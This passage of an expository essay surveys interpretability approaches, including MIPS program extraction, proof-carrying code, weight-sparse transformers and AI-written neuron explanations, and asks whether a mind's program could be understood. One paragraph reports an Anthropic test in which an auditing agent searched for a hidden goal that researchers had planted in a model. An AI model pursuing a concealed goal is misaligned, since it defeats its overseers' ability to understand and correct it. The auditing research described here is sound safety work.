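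Readers of *Cognitive Emulation* complained that it said what Conjecture wanted to build but not how. One argued that such a system would be harder to build than any other general AI, and that the approach resembled the research that failed before neural networks took over. Another pointed out that dividing a system into components does not make it readable, so someone would have to show that a particular design was. Conjecture had conceded that its approach would be slower. It compared Deep Blue, a chess computer that took extensive custom work by people, with AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself and was much stronger. Since Conjecture never published a system that reasoned like a person, its closure is weak evidence about whether people could understand one.

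### From trained networks to ordinary code

Another approach is to let training find a method and then translate the result into code that people can read. Eric Michaud and colleagues did this in 2024 with a technique called MIPS, which they described in *Opening the AI Black Box*. They applied it to small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a few numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS works roughly as follows:

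1. It trains networks on a task and picks a very small one that does the task correctly.
2. It records the hidden state on many inputs. If the network has learned a neat method, the states gather at a limited number of points, and MIPS labels each point with whole numbers or binary digits.
3. It makes a table that gives the next label and the output for every combination of label and input.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table, and writes them as a program in the language Python.

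One of the tasks was to add two binary numbers, reading a pair of digits at a time from the right. The core of the program that MIPS recovered is

output = b XOR c XOR d

new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

Here c and d are the current digits, b is the carry, and XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 (11 in binary) and 1 (01), the program starts with b = 0 and reads 1 and 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1. It then reads 1 and 0, writes 0 and carries 1 again, and finally writes the carried 1. The result is 100, or 4. MIPS found the carry in the network's hidden state without any prior information about carrying. Anyone who reads these two lines can explain every answer the network gives and predict its answers to new sums.

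MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 of them, but missed 13 that MIPS got right.

All of these tasks had short programs, so the compression premise was unlikely to be true of the networks. Even so, MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks. It needs hidden states that form a regular pattern, and networks often learn less regular ones, as did the network ARC trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers. A network that had memorised the world's capitals would present another problem, because no formula would be much shorter than a table of the capitals.

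### Proof without understanding

Max Tegmark, who worked on MIPS, had already proposed a use for such translations that would not require people to read them. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), he and Steve Omohundro suggested that AI systems should turn what networks have learned into code and prove mathematically that the code meets a precisely stated requirement. A simple program would check the proof line by line, and computers would run only code that had a valid proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is routine, so nobody would have to trust the AI system that found it. A checker can be only a few hundred lines long, so people can examine it thoroughly.

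A checked proof can provide certainty with very little understanding, as the four-colour theorem shows. Almost a century after Kempe published his faulty proof, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found one that worked. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that any map containing it can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that does. Other mathematicians later reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version that a proof-checking program had verified from start to finish.

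Mathematicians can follow the strategy of this proof and confidently predict that any new map will need at most four colours. But their only known explanation for why all 633 arrangements are harmless is that a computer checked them. The makers of a mind's program could be in a similar position. If they had a checked proof that the program never sends a message without permission, they could rely on that without knowing how it decides what to write. Because a proof can give this assurance without an understanding of the program, Gross and colleagues took only short proofs as a sign of understanding.

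The main objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is that many requirements are hard to state precisely. A programmer can define "sends a message without permission" in terms of what a computer does. To define "harms nobody", they would also need an exact model of the world outside the computer, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model. Nobody can define "behaves like a human being" at all. Proofs might therefore help people limit what a mind's program does, but they seem a poor way to find out how it works.

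### Networks with few connections

A network might also be easier to understand if its training forced it to be simple. Leo Gao, who defended the aim of understanding networks fully, worked on this at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on computer code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and reset the others to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A weight of zero is the same as a missing connection, so each neuron could affect only a few others. Superposition needs many connections, so this limit discourages it.

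Some of the results are easy to understand. In Python, a piece of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One model's circuit for matching the marks uses two neurons in the first layer, one that detects quotation marks of either kind and one that tells the two kinds apart. Later, part of an attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the text ends, and the model predicts a matching mark.

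Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a longer list would dilute the average, so they expected the model to sometimes close one bracket where it needed to close two, and it did. This meets both halves of the definition of understanding, because they explained the model's behaviour from its parts and used the explanation to predict a mistake they had not yet seen.

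To measure the improvement, Gao and colleagues removed as much as they could from each network while keeping it good at a simple task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, networks that predicted text about equally well. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked, but only by including more connections. When they instead removed only the circuit's few parts, the network did much worse at the task.

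Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse network takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense one of the same ability. Today's chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. Setting more weights to zero also makes a network of a given size less capable. Larger networks ease this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama, the model inside Centaur, has roughly a thousand times as many.

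It might take less computation to use a sparse network as a guide to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together with *bridges*, simple conversions between the two networks' activity at each layer. A text can then pass through some layers of each network and still produce a good prediction. A researcher could change a readable part of the sparse network, convert the change and see how it affects the dense one. As with Anthropic's features, the explanation would be limited by how closely the substitute matches the original.

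A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for explanations of single weights. Such explanations are hard to find in dense networks because one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The study examined a sparse network for computer code, a sparse and a dense network trained on simple stories, and a small dense language model, Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones.

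The study also counts the zeros as explained, which inflates the total. In a network with 999 zeros in every thousand weights, the total would be 99.9 percent even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights. Someone who can explain each weight separately must still work out how the weights act together.

### Explanations written by AI systems

Even if every part of a mind's program were readable, there would probably be too many parts for people to read. Some researchers have therefore given the job to AI systems. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. To test each description, the researchers had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity at each point in a text, then compared the prediction with the real activity. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions,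 or about 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

More recent systems carry out whole investigations. In July 2025 Anthropic reported a test of an AI agent it had built to examine other models. The agent had to find the hidden goal in the model that Lindsey and colleagues had also studied. It could question the model and see which features were active, and it succeeded in 13 percent of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so a newer agent might do much better.

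Anthropic could calculate these rates because other researchers had planted the goal and knew the right answer. Nobody would know the answer in advance for a program that simulates a mind, but its makers could still test many of an AI system's explanations of the program by experiment. For instance, if an explanation attributed the program's memory for names to a certain group of neurons, the makers could disable the group and see whether the program forgot names but remembered faces.

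Whether the makers would then understand the program depends on whether they can follow the report. Someone who follows its reasoning, and can use it to predict what will happen in a new case, understands that behaviour, no matter who wrote the explanation. Students, for example, learn most of what they know about the heart from textbooks. Someone who cannot follow the report, and believes it because earlier reports were right, is only trusting it. That person is in a weaker position than mathematicians who accept the four-colour theorem, because a simple program can check the theorem's proof, but none can check that an explanation in ordinary language is true and leaves out nothing important.

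People can also read only so much. An AI system might eventually explain thousands of prompts a day, but a person who spent ten minutes on each explanation could read only about 50. Automation therefore makes explanations easier to find but leaves the comprehension premise largely unchanged, unless the AI systems can also combine thousands of explanations into a few general ones.

### Whether the difficulty lies in the design

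All these projects assume that how engineers build a program greatly affects how hard it is to understand. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn questions this in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). People on the forum LessWrong often blamed the obscurity of neural networks on their huge matrices, or tables of numbers, and some concluded that engineers should build AI from other components. 1a3orn thinks the difficulty comes mainly from what the networks learn. A program that can continue almost any text must represent an understanding of the entire world, and 1a3orn expects this to be hard to read whatever form the program takes. 1a3orn considers matrices by far the easiest to understand of the known ways to build general intelligence.

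Writing a program in ordinary code doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. Leahy and Alfour retell a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, which has millions of lines of code and thousands of settings that affect one another. According to the story, programmers who change one line have to run millions of tests, which takes days. The story is secondhand, and the database's complexity probably comes as much from decades of hasty repairs as from the difficulty of storing data.

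One reader answered 1a3orn by imagining a version of ChatGPT that a huge team of skilled programmers had written by hand in Python. Someone who looked inside would find a chess engine for playing chess, an algebra package for solving equations, a routine that checks rhymes for writing poems, and a long list of facts about penguins and every other subject. This program would be much easier to understand than a neural network. However, the reader assumed that it would work as well as the real ChatGPT, which is the point in dispute. Rhyme and metre are a small part of what makes a poem good, and Cyc, the largest real attempt to write down common sense, never achieved it.

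The sparse networks are better evidence. They predicted text about as well as the dense ones, so they had presumably learned about as much, yet their circuits were 16 times smaller. The form of a program therefore makes some difference. But the comparison covers only simple tasks, and sparse networks are still made of matrices. A 16-fold reduction also wouldn't be enough for a mind's program. Cherniak's billion statements would shrink to about 60 million, which would take nearly two years to read at one per second without sleep.

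1a3orn's argument supports the size premise more than the compression premise. It gives a good reason to think that a program with a person's knowledge must be large, but a large collection of separate facts can be as easy to use as a telephone directory. The program would be hard to understand if the part that selects and combines the facts were also large and irregular. The argument doesn't rule out the simpler, non-human design that Cherniak allowed for.

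Engineers who want to simulate a human mind can simplify less freely, because a simpler design might not reproduce the mistakes that people make. Conjecture wanted its systems to reason in clean, readable steps and also to fail in the ways people do. If Cherniak was right that the mind is a kludge, it may be impossible to build a system that does both.
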